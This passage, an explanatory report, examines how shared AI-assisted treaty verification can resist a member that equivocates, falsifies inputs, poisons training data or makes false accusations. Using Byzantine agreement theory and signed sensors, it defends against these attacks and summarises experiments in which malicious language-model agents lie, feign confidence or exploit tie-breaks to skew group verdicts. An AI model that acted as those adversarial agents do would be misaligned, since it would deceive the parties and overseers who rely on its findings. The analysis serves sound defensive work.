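# Defending shared AI verification systems against a member who supplies false data

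## What a shared verification system is and how a member can deceive it

A shared verification system is an arrangement in which several parties who distrust one another pool their data so that a common mechanism can check whether they all follow a rule. In the systems covered here, an AI model does all or much of the checking. The parties may be states under a treaty, companies under a safety agreement, or hospitals under a reporting standard. Each party is a *member*, and the individual devices, datasets or model updates it supplies are its *sources*. One member may control thousands of sources. The system is vulnerable to deception because the members being checked also supply the evidence.

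Rivals would accept a shared verification system because none of them wants to be the only one showing restraint. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same, since it would fall behind. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would be better off cooperating. They call the party that tries to show its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. Under some agreements, every state has both roles.

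Two states can check each other's compliance with a treaty through mutual inspection. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and finds that bilateral treaties use mutual inspection 95% of the time. Treaties with many parties use an institution's inspectors about ten times as often as bilateral ones do. The number of arrangements alone is a reason to do so, since seven states that all inspect one another need 42. Every finding would also come from an interested party.

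Secrecy is another reason to share a verification system. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive checks. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws the lesson for AI that every added measure of assurance may expose something of strategic value. A shared machine seems to offer a way to limit that exposure, because it could read data that no rival may read and release only a verdict. Harack and colleagues propose roughly such a system, a data centre that all sides have verified and that runs privacy-preserving computations. It would be the first of its kind, and Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military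 AI Risks*, call a universally trusted computing architecture for weapons verification an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge.

### What exists and what is only a proposal

No international body verifies AI today (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). The closest working model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog.

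IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* lists three sources of information that the agency uses: the state's reports, the agency's own inspections and measurements, and everything else, such as open sources and third parties. Analysts check whether a state's declarations are consistent with one another, and then whether they fit what the agency has collected. According to Krawec, a nuclear facility submits an itemised list of its material, with type, quantity, form and location, and the agency compares the list with physical data from its inspectors. A discrepancy may mean that material has been lost or diverted. Krawec also describes a database that gathers news, journal articles and social media posts twice a day. Software ranks each item by likely relevance before an analyst confirms or discards it.

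AI already has a modest role in nuclear verification. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, report that the agency uses machine learning on open sources to check that state declarations are complete. The software helps people sift the material, but people draw the conclusions. An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends the same approach for the Biological Weapons Convention, with AI as a support tool that never decides whether a state is complying.

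The IAEA's results suggest that checking what a state declares is much easier than checking that it has declared everything. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field verifications. For 75 states it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others with the same set of agreements in force, it could reach that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. An EU statement of June 2026 gives the 2025 figures as 75 and 63.

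Shared verification systems for AI exist only as proposals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a Global AI Monitoring Network that would pool power-grid data, chip-export data and patterns of cloud use, with on-site inspections where something looks odd. It is partly modelled on the nuclear test-ban organisation's network of 337 monitoring facilities. Daley imagines a US-Chinese agreement under which a jointly governed secretariat compares reports of chip use with chip inventories. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) propose using inventories, satellite images and electricity records. They expect states to share the electricity records fairly readily because these are less sensitive than other intelligence.

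Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. Many of these technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. The newest proposal is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers. They sort the options into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and also say that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

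Much of this work concerns declared data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record all traffic in and out of a known cluster and excludes undeclared computing from its scope. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that they focus less on finding hidden capacity than on controlling known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. A cheating member would exploit the weakest checks, so the running example in the following sections starts with hidden capacity.

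### Seven states and a hidden data centre

Suppose that seven states, A to G, sign a treaty under which each must declare every data centre with the computing power of 10,000 or more H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts. The seven share a model that estimates each state's total AI computing from power meters on its grid, its register of AI chips, and satellite images of its territory. Each state supplies its own meter readings and register, while the images come from all seven, since any state may photograph any other. Every state sends its data to the other six and runs its own copy of the model, so that none has to trust a computer run by another state.

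G has declared data centres with 50,000 chips. It has another 10,000 in a secret building. The correct estimate for G is therefore 60,000 chips, but G wants the model to produce 50,000.

The number of members is *n*, here seven, and the number of dishonest ones is *f*, here one. Everyone knows *n*, but only the dishonest members have any idea of *f*, so designers have to choose the largest *f* they are willing to defend against. Dishonest members *collude* when they coordinate their lies; if F helps its ally G, *f* is two. Computer scientists call a member *Byzantine* if it may deviate in any way, including lying selectively and colluding. This assumption is pessimistic but reasonable between rival states. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, assumes as the worst case that a government conspires with all of its domestic companies.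 On that assumption, a hundred companies from one country amount to a single dishonest member, and a system that counts them as a hundred independent members greatly overstates *n*.

The model also has to learn what a data centre looks like. The seven members could pool labelled records of known sites, or they could use *federated learning*. In federated learning, each member trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model's internal numbers, which the system merges. States would probably prefer this, since few governments want to hand over grid data from around a military base. However, the other six members would see G's changes without seeing the records behind them.

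Koopmanschap and Barten give figures on how hard it is to hide 10,000 chips from each of the three kinds of source. Satellites are G's biggest worry. A single site holding all the chips needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower could stand out, since only 3% of smaller commercial buildings in the US have one. One image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that. If G splits its chips among ten sites, each can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

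The other two sources, power use and chip registers, are weaker still. The power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw steady loads too. Public information ties 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that around a million would stay unaccounted for after further investigation. G needs one percent of that million. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner tries to hide them, though they acknowledge that their detection threshold rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines hiding data centers on the seabed, but it remains unclear whether anyone could build one there large enough to train a frontier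 model.

And all of this concerns what outsiders can find with honest data. G supplies some of the data.

### Five ways to deceive the other six

G could *equivocate*, which means telling different members different things about the same matter. For example, it could send A, B and C a meter file that includes the extra 10 megawatts, and D, E and F a file that doesn't. The copies of the model would then produce different results for G, and the states could spend a year arguing over whose copy is broken. That deadlock would be enough for G, even if no one believed the low number.

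A *false input* is a report that is the same for every member but does not match the facts. For example, G might remove 10,000 chips from its register or attribute the building's electricity use to a nearby smelter. All seven copies would then match but be wrong. A cryptographic signature on each meter reading would not help if G has run a cable that bypasses the meter.

Sometimes a member can deceive the system through *silence* alone. For example, G's meters go offline for a quarter, and G blames a storm. Others will notice the gap, as Cankaya points out about monitors that stop sending their records, but the gap doesn't prove that G cheated. The IAEA (2026) wrote to Iran on 29 January 2026 that without declarations, reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared nuclear material. Iran replied four days later that acts of aggression and continuing threats had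 made normal safeguards legally untenable. In February the agency stopped all field verification in the country because of the military conflict, as its Director General told the board in June 2026. The war was real, but the missing data would look the same whether or not Iran was also hiding something.

In *data poisoning*, G acts before the checking starts. It supplies training data or model updates chosen to make the learned model err. For example, it might contribute several hundred records in which buildings with a certain type of chiller are labelled "cold store". The model will then overlook a hidden data centre with that type of chiller, even if G's meters and everyone's images are accurate. Good overall test scores do not rule out such an attack. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proves, for a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound, that monitoring overall accuracy cannot reveal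 an attack on a rare class, and hidden data centres are surely a rare class. Researchers at the Israeli institute INSS add that screening tools have difficulty detecting poisoned samples designed to look valid.

The last trick is *false accusation*. G submits doctored images that show cooling towers on a warehouse in C, and hopes the others will expel C. Even if C clears its name, it does so after months of suspicion, and when somebody later accuses G, the charge sounds like one more squabble. Automation may make this easier. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want anomalies in computing data to trigger inspections automatically, because states have historically failed to demand inspections when a great power backed the violator. That is a sensible remedy for a real problem, but it would also let a member who can forge an anomaly send inspectors to a rival without making an accusation in its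 own name.

### Tolerance, detection, attribution, exclusion

The other six members may want four things from a defence. *Tolerance* means the estimate stays correct despite a lie. *Detection* means noticing the lie, *attribution* means showing who told it, and *exclusion* means removing that member. A defence can provide one of these without providing the next.

If the designers have built the model so that one bad data stream hardly changes the result, the estimate for G stays near 60,000 despite G's false meter readings, and the deception fails. But if the model outputs only a number, nobody can tell from it that G tried to cheat, and G can try again next month with a better forgery.

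So the designers add an alarm for any state whose meters and images disagree, and the alarm goes off for G. The six now know that something is wrong with the evidence, but not what. G may have falsified its meters, C may have doctored the images to frame G, or a meter may have broken. They may also no longer have a usable estimate, in which case the system can detect false data but no longer tolerate it. Cankaya makes the same point about technical checks: a mismatch does not show whether an evasion attempt, a cosmic ray or a software error caused it. Deterrence weakens if cheats can blame a malfunction, but the agreement collapses under false alarms if the verifier treats every bug as a violation.

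Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Suppose G has an even chance of setting off the alarm and would lose ten times its expected gain if caught. Its expected loss is then 0.5 × 10 = 5 times the gain, so cheating is not worthwhile. If the others can trace the lie to G in only one alarm out of ten, the expected loss drops to 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5 times the gain, and cheating becomes worthwhile even though the alarm is just as likely to go off.

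Attribution can take years even when neutral inspectors gather evidence on the suspect's own soil. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at three places in Iran that Iran had not declared, and from 2020 on the agency asked for explanations. By the agency's account, Iran gave either no answers or technically implausible ones, and tried to sanitise the sites. Only in 2025, about five years after the detection, did the IAEA's Director General report the conclusion that the places had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme, which ran until the early 2000s. The six states in the example face harder conditions, because they have to rely mostly on one another's word.

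The finding did not remove Iran from the system either. In January 2026 the agency was still writing to Tehran for declarations because it needed them. The six might likewise prove beyond doubt that G lied and then find that the treaty requires a unanimous vote to expel anyone, or that F will not vote against its ally. They might also wrongly expel C on the basis of G's doctored images, which would be exclusion without attribution. If they do expel G, they will lose its meter readings and chip register and have only their satellites to watch the building, which will keep running.

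## Agreement: making sure every member sees the same report

G's easiest attack is equivocation, or sending different versions of a report to different members. This leaves the copies of the model with different data. *Agreement* means that all honest members use the same version of each report. Members cannot guarantee it just by comparing the versions they received, because a member can also lie about what it received.

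*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents this problem as a story. Generals of the Byzantine army have surrounded an enemy city and must agree on a common plan, but they can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. Lamport later explained that he used the story to attract attention.

The general problem reduces to a simpler one, in which a single commander sends an order to *n* − 1 lieutenants. With a reporting state as the commander and the other states as lieutenants, the two conditions are:

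- IC1: all honest recipients use the same value.
- IC2: if the sender is honest, every honest recipient uses the value it sent.

IC stands for interactive consistency. Recipients could satisfy IC1 alone by ignoring every report and always writing down zero, or IC2 alone by believing whatever the sender tells them. Satisfying both is hard because recipients don't know who is honest. The seven states have to solve the problem seven times, once for each state's report, and afterwards every honest state's copy of the model holds the same seven files.

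### Why three members cannot cope with one liar

A simple example has only three states, A, B and G, one of which is dishonest. G reports its power draw, which is really 60 megawatts, to A and B, which then tell each other what they received. Because the messages carry no signatures, B can tell A that G reported any number.

Suppose B is the liar. G sends 60 to A and B, but B tells A that G sent 50. A has now received 60 directly from G and 50 through B. Since G is honest, IC2 requires A to use 60.

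Now suppose G is the liar and B is honest. G sends 60 to A and 50 to B, and B truthfully tells A that it received 50. A has the same two messages as before, so it can't tell the two situations apart and has to use 60 again.

B has the same problem with the values swapped. It holds a 50 from G and hears about a 60 from A. For all B knows, G honestly sent 50 to both of them and A is lying, in which case IC2 requires B to use 50. So A uses 60 and B uses 50, which violates IC1 because both are honest and they disagree. Asking more questions doesn't help if the liar repeats the same lies. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal reasoning like this, because they have seen equally plausible proofs of false results, but this result also has a rigorous proof.

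The impossibility extends to larger groups. Suppose a protocol let six members cope with two liars. A, B and G could then use it to cope with one liar among three, with each state running the software of two simulated members. A dishonest state would corrupt at most two simulated members, which the protocol can handle. The honest simulated members would all reach the same value, and the honest states would adopt it. But three states can't cope with one liar, so no such six-member protocol can exist. The same reasoning applies whenever the members fit into three groups of at most *f* each, so agreement requires *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

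For seven states, the limit is two dishonest members. If F helps G lie, the other five will still agree, but if E joins them, agreement is no longer guaranteed. A government that secretly directs three of the seven members can do what A, B and G did in the thought experiment, so *f* is three.

Lamport and colleagues prove that getting states to agree to within a megawatt is just as hard as getting them to agree exactly. Suppose three states could agree to within a megawatt despite one liar. G could then use the scheme to send a yes-or-no message, with 50 megawatts for yes and 60 for no. A recipient that ends up with 51 or below reads yes, and one with 59 or above reads no. If its number falls in between, it asks the other recipient and copies its answer, or chooses no if neither has an answer. If G is honest, an honest recipient ends up within a megawatt of the number G sent and reads the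 message correctly. If G is the liar, both recipients are honest and end up within a megawatt of each other, so one can't read yes while the other reads no. The three states would then have reached exact agreement, which is impossible.

### How four members can

With a fourth state, C, the honest members can outvote a single liar in three steps. First, G sends its number to A, B and C. Each of them then forwards the number it received to the other two. Finally, each takes the majority of the three numbers it holds, one direct and two relayed, or a default value fixed in advance if there is no majority.

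Suppose G is honest and C is dishonest. G sends 60 to everyone, but C tells A and B that it received 50. A holds 60 from G, 60 from B and 50 from C, so it uses 60. B does the same, so C's false report has no effect.

If G is dishonest, then A, B and C are all honest. Each truthfully forwards the number it received from G, so all three end up with the same set of numbers, whatever G sends. If G sends 60 to A and B and 50 to C, all three hold two 60s and a 50, and all three use 60. If G sends 50, 55 and 60, all three find no majority and use the default.

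With more liars, the procedure is recursive. Each recipient forwards the number it received by acting as the sender in a version of the procedure that withstands one fewer liar. Seven states that want to withstand two liars need three rounds and 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages for each report, or 1,092 for all seven. Computers can easily handle that many messages, but the diplomatic requirements may be harder to meet. Every state needs a direct line to every other, messages must arrive intact, and recipients must know who sent each message and notice when one is missing.

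In the running example, G sends a file with the extra 10 megawatts to three states and one without it to the other three. Under this procedure, all six end up with three copies of each version. Because that is a tie, they all use the default, which the treaty could define as "no valid report". The states avoid the year of arguing over whose copy of the model is broken, and G gains no more than it would have by sending nothing.

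### What signatures and delays change

All of this assumes that B can misquote G. If states sign their reports and nobody can forge a signature, B can't misquote G, and the three-member problem becomes easy to solve. Suppose G sends a signed report of 60 to A and a signed report of 50 to B. After A and B exchange these reports, each has both and applies the same rule, such as treating contradictory reports as no report. G's signatures on the two reports also prove that it equivocated.

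Lamport and colleagues show that with signatures, honest members can agree however many traitors there are. Suppose G conspires with C, D, E and F, so that only two of the seven states, A and B, are honest. The conspirators' best hope is to hold back a second file and show it to A at the last moment, leaving A with two files and B with one. To prevent this, each recipient signs a file before passing it on, and files circulate until they carry five recipients' signatures. If A receives a new file with fewer signatures, A still has time to forward it to B. If the file already carries five, at most four came from conspirators, so B must have signed it and already has it. Either way, A and B end up with the same files.

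This result applies to sharing one state's report, not to voting. Suppose the seven states use the same method to vote on whether G has broken the treaty, each submitting its own finding. A, B and C report a violation, while D, E, F and G falsely deny it. Signatures ensure that A, B and C count the same votes, but they still lose four to three. A different counting rule would not help, because three honest states accusing a guilty one look the same as three dishonest states accusing an innocent one. A rule that sided with the three would let any three liars convict any state. A majority vote on members' own findings needs an honest majority, *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1, so seven states can tolerate at most three dishonest ones.

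The signature method also depends on timing. It works in rounds, and a round ends only when everyone knows that no more messages are on their way. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) proves that agreement again requires *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, even with signatures, if delivery times have a limit that nobody knows, or a known limit that holds only after some unknown moment.

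Their proof also divides the members into three groups. E, F and G are dishonest, A and B form one honest group, and C and D form the other. Suppose first that C and D are silent and the other five all report that G is compliant. A protocol built to survive three faulty members can't wait forever for two silent ones, so A and B must eventually decide "compliant", since C and D may only be slow and about to report the same. Likewise, if A and B were silent and the other five reported a violation, C and D would decide "violation". Now suppose E, F and G create both situations at once. They tell A and B that G is compliant and tell C and D that it isn't, while a slow network delays all messages between the two honest groups. A and B then decide "compliant", while C and D decide "violation". Signatures don't prevent this, because E, F and G signed both versions themselves and the honest groups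 can't compare them until the delayed messages arrive.

Dwork and colleagues note that earlier work had shown that if delays have no limit, no protocol of the kind they study can guarantee a decision when even one member simply crashes.

| What the seven states assume | Condition | Dishonest states they can bear |
|---|---|---|
| No signatures, known limit on delays | *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 | 2 |
| Signatures, known limit on delays, sharing one state's report | none | any number |
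| Signatures, known limit on delays, majority vote on each state's own finding | *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1 | 3 |
| Limit on delays unknown or not yet in force, with or without signatures | *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 | 2 |

Seven states that want their system to work in a crisis should plan for two faulty members. They could justify a more generous row by setting a two-week deadline and treating delays as predictable, since they report every few months rather than every few milliseconds. That is probably fine in peacetime. But a state that misses the deadline counts as faulty even if a storm or an attack on its cables was to blame, and Dwork and colleagues warn that a limit set too low could soon make every participant look faulty. Honest states that miss the deadline also use up the allowance meant for dishonest ones.

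### When everyone hears the same lie

Instead of sending different files, G might tell all six states that it draws 50 megawatts. The six compare what they received and find no discrepancy, so IC1 holds. IC2 applies only to honest senders, so G can't violate it. G has followed every step of the protocol, and all seven copies of the model receive the same false number.

In applying their results to computers, Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that solving the generals' problem only ensures that every processor uses the same ones. For important inputs they recommend several separate devices, such as additional radars in a missile defence system. The processors still have to agree on what each radar reported, so adding devices increases the need for agreement.

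In the treaty, the satellites of the other six states correspond to the additional radars. G's electricity meters don't, however many there are, because G controls them all and can make them all give the same false reading. If the readings are independent, members can combine them so that a minority of false ones does little harm. The median, for instance, tolerates nearly half being false. Agreement then ensures that every member computes the median of the same list.

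In the generals' story, the loyal generals must agree, and they should also not let a few traitors talk them into a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues say the second requirement is hard to formalise because one would have to define a bad plan, and they don't try. Instead, they suggest a majority vote of the generals' opinions. A few traitors can swing that vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and Lamport and colleagues argue that neither decision could then be called bad.

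That is reasonable for generals choosing between attack and retreat, but much less reassuring for a verification system, where the question has a right answer. Suppose A, B and C think their satellite images show a cooling tower on G's secret building, while D, E and F see only a warehouse. All six are honest, and G breaks the tie by voting for the warehouse. The decision is wrong, since the building holds 10,000 chips. A competent cheat also causes close votes, as G did by hiding the building so that honest observers would disagree.

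In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) report a flaw in their own protocol, which issues a certificate when enough language-model agents sign the same verdict. In their example, eight honest agents split five to three, with the majority finding the evidence for a claim insufficient. Two dishonest agents then joined the minority, tying the vote at five each. The published tie-break rule favoured the minority's verdict, and five signatures were enough for a certificate, so the protocol issued a valid one for a verdict that most honest agents had rejected. The dishonest agents needed only to know the rules and did not have to forge anything or equivocate. The researchers fixed the flaw with four lines of code that block certificates when the vote is tied.

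Honest members can even produce a false certificate on their own. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) considers validators that authenticate correctly, answer on time, tell everyone the same thing and still approve something they should have rejected. The model is theoretical, but its main concern applies directly to the seven states. Validators that share a model, training data or evidence are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. If a certificate requires five signatures out of seven, two dishonest states and three honest ones that make the same mistake can certify that G has no hidden data centre. The risk is greater in the running example because all seven states run the same model. If G has taught that model to overlook a certain type of chiller, the honest copies will all overlook it and agree. Using seven different models would help to the extent that their errors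 differ, which the states would have to measure. He and Yu cite an old experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together.

### Do language models reach agreement?

The theorems describe what a well-designed protocol can achieve. A group of language models that are simply asked to talk things over may not achieve the same result, and several recent experiments have tested whether they do.

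*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested groups of agents on a very easy task. Each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer any particular number. In every round, the agents announce a number with a justification, read the other announcements, and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop or after 50 rounds. A run succeeds if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. In 600 runs with no adversary, the agents succeeded 41.6% of the time. A short program that collects every agent's number and picks the smallest would have succeeded in all of them.

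The larger model, Qwen3-14B, had a much higher success rate than the smaller Qwen3-8B, at 67.4% compared with 15.8%. Success rates fell as groups grew, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. The larger model's success rate also fell, from 75.4% to 59.1%, when the instructions mentioned that malicious agents might be present, although none were.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four adversaries to eight honest agents running the larger model. Even one adversary sharply reduced success. The groups rarely settled on a corrupted number and mostly ran out of time without agreeing. For a treaty, this is the less alarming kind of failure, but it would still benefit G because the system would never reach a verdict against G. These adversaries were also weak because they had to send the same message to everyone, so they couldn't send the conflicting messages that make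 the generals' problem hard.

With up to three adversaries among eleven agents, these groups met the 3*f* + 1 bound but still failed. That doesn't refute the theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested this with a small Llama model playing a similar game. Fifteen honest agents often failed to agree even when there were few enough adversaries for the theory to guarantee a solution. Anand and Pappas then gave each honest agent a classical filter that removes the highest and lowest numbers before the agent sees them, as many at each end as there are adversaries. Agreement rose to about 100%, and stayed there when they set the filter for six adversaries but there were only four, two or none.

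The adversaries in that experiment didn't know about the filter, and they pushed towards the extremes, which it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a subtler adversary could stay inside the honest range. Still, the experiment suggests that the seven states should let an ordinary program settle which file counts as each state's report before showing the files to a model.

The models in both experiments are small and dated. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested newer ones, from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, on staffing problems in which each agent knows one fact that the others lack. None of the agents was adversarial. When four agents could explain their estimates to each other, 91.7% of the groups reached agreement and were close to the right answer. Four of the six models did this in all 40 runs, another in 39, and the smallest Claude model in 21.

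The share fell to 38.3% on a harder task with six agents, one contract described twice in different units and another that had been cancelled. Gao scored agreement and accuracy separately. When agents on the harder task could exchange only numbers, 38 of 240 groups agreed, but 37 of those agreed on a wrong answer. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports something similar for small open models, some of which reach confident agreement on false claims through discussion.

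### Seven agents, six of them malicious

One experiment seems to contradict the theorem. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave school mathematics problems to networks of seven agents, up to six of them malicious. The classical limit for seven agents is two malicious ones, but a fully connected network with six still got nine out of ten problems right.

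The supposedly malicious agents, though, were just a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with ordinary instructions to solve the problem. The honest agent was GPT-4o-mini. Zheng and colleagues had picked the ten problems because weak models tend to get them wrong, yet 62.86% of the agents had the right answer before any discussion. The one honest agent gave a seventh of all answers, so even if it was always right, the other agents must have been right at least 57% of the time.

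In a later test, all six weak agents did start out wrong, and the group still recovered. Zheng and colleagues weighted each agent's answer by a confidence score read from the model's internal activations. G would hardly let its rivals read its system's internals, and if G reports the score itself, it can report any score it likes.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested confidence weighting with one adversary among seven agents, which claimed complete confidence in its wrong answers. On commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, confidence weighting lowered average accuracy from 69.0% to 14.3%. Their own method ignores what senders claim about themselves. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards up to *F* of those it rates below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. With this method, accuracy on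 the same questions stayed at 69.5%. On mathematics competition problems, with four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol and three adversaries, the honest majority was right 93.3% of the time with their method and 10.0% with confidence weighting.

Lee and colleagues also identified which communication networks suit this method. If every agent may ignore *F* neighbours, a poorly connected network can split into groups that no longer listen to each other. To prevent this, they require that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one contains an agent with at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside its group. Seven fully connected agents meet this condition for *F* = 3, because the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, each linked to at least four agents outside the group. Sparser networks that met the condition performed about as well as fully connected ones.

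So three adversaries among seven agents are tolerable here, one more than the classical limit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a different problem. In the generals' story, a lieutenant can learn what the commander ordered only from people who may lie. In a mathematics problem, every agent has the question and can work out the answer. For example, Zheng and colleagues used a problem about the total price of twelve concert tickets at $40 each, with 5% off every ticket after the tenth. An agent that can do the arithmetic will get $476 even if the other six say $480. Lee and colleagues state explicitly that their tasks have objectively verifiable answers and that their method depends on agents being good at judging them.

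The seven states can't work out G's power draw by reasoning alone. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a situation much closer to theirs. An object moves from place to place, and each of five agents sees only some of the moves. Together they have enough information to work out where it ended up, but no agent can do so alone. Before discussion, more than three-quarters of the votes were "unknown". After discussion, when all five agents were honest, a majority reached the right answer in 72.50% of runs.

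Then the agent that had seen the last move began to lie. It might invent an extra move or pass off an old report as the latest, much as G might present last year's chip register as current. The share of runs in which most of the other four agents found the true location fell to 14.17%. About half the failures ended with a majority for the false location, and the rest ended with no majority. The models were GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. Grok-4.5 did best when all the agents were honest and worst when one lied.

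One liar among five agents is within the 3*f* + 1 bound, so a classical protocol could have guaranteed that the other four received the same report, but that report would still have been false. Yan and colleagues also found that honest agents kept repeating the lie after the liar had left the discussion. Adding observers who had seen nothing themselves made false majorities rarer but did not help the group find the truth, because the observers brought no new evidence about where the object was.

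## Authenticity: proving where data came from, and why that does not make it true

Once all seven states hold the same file from G, the other six still need to know whether the numbers in it came from G's meters, because G could have typed them in by hand. The six might ask to install their own meter in G's substation, but then G would wonder what other data the device was sending them.

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on this problem for nearly two decades. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician there, described the solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). He calls the state with the sensor on its soil the *host* and the state that reads the sensor's data the *monitor*, and he assumes that both are deceitful.

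### A sensor that both sides can trust

The simplest design is a sealed meter that encrypts its readings with a key known only to the monitor, say A. This would suit A, but G couldn't read the data leaving its territory, which might include the position of a missile as well as the power readings.

So the meter has to send its readings in readable form. It adds a *digital signature*, a number computed from the reading and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only a holder of the secret key can produce one. If somebody changes a 60 to a 50 on the way, the check fails. An old reading that is resent would still pass, so the meter also has to sign a date or serial number with each reading.

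That leaves a dispute no outsider can settle. If A built the meter, A may have kept a copy of the key. When a signed reading of 60 appears, G can say that A forged it, and G may be right. If G holds the key instead, A can accuse G of forgery in the same way.

Simmons proposes chaining two or more authentication channels, each with its own secret. In the treaty, each of the seven states might put a signing chip in the meter's housing. A's chip signs the reading, B's chip signs the reading together with A's signature, and so on up to G's. Recipients accept a reading only if all seven signatures are valid. A forger then needs all seven keys, so even six conspirators can't forge a reading without the seventh noticing. Each state has to trust only its own chip. G can read everything that leaves the substation, and an arbitrator who trusts none of the seven can still check that they all signed.

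The chain also stops G from disowning embarrassing readings, because a forger would need the other six keys as well as G's. If G's key were the only one, G could publish it on the internet and then say that anyone might have forged the readings.

The system can therefore prevent forgery even if six of its seven members are dishonest, whereas agreement in the general case can tolerate only two. But when a chain needs every signature, any member can stop the data, as G could by simply switching off its chip.

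A signature can also carry a hidden message, as Simmons discovered. In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), he recalls a 1978 American plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets had to be able to verify the signature on each message, and the Americans had to be unable to forge it. But some signature methods allow many valid signatures for the same message. A device that can choose between two of them can send one secret bit, and ten bits can identify any one of up to 1,024 silos. According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited* (2018), the National Security Agency thought the hidden channel would work in theory but be easy to prevent in practice. One remedy is a signature method that allows only one valid signature per message.

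Each side also wants to be the last to handle the hardware before use, but only one can be. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) propose that the two sides design the device together and that the host then check several identical copies for leaks. The monitor would pick one copy at random for use and another to take home and examine.

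Suppose there are five copies and the host has doctored two. The chance that the monitor installs a doctored copy and takes home a clean one is 2/5 × 3/4, or 30%. The chance that it takes home a doctored one is 40%. If the host doctors only one copy, both chances are 20%. Those are poor odds for a host that would face serious consequences if caught, provided the monitor's engineers can find the alteration. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive, partly because someone has to keep track of every copy.

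Simmons assumes that a suitable sensor exists and that deception is possible only by forging, changing or resending its data. His scheme is a convincing answer to that problem, but it does not check whether the sensor measures the right thing.

### Signatures in the test-ban network

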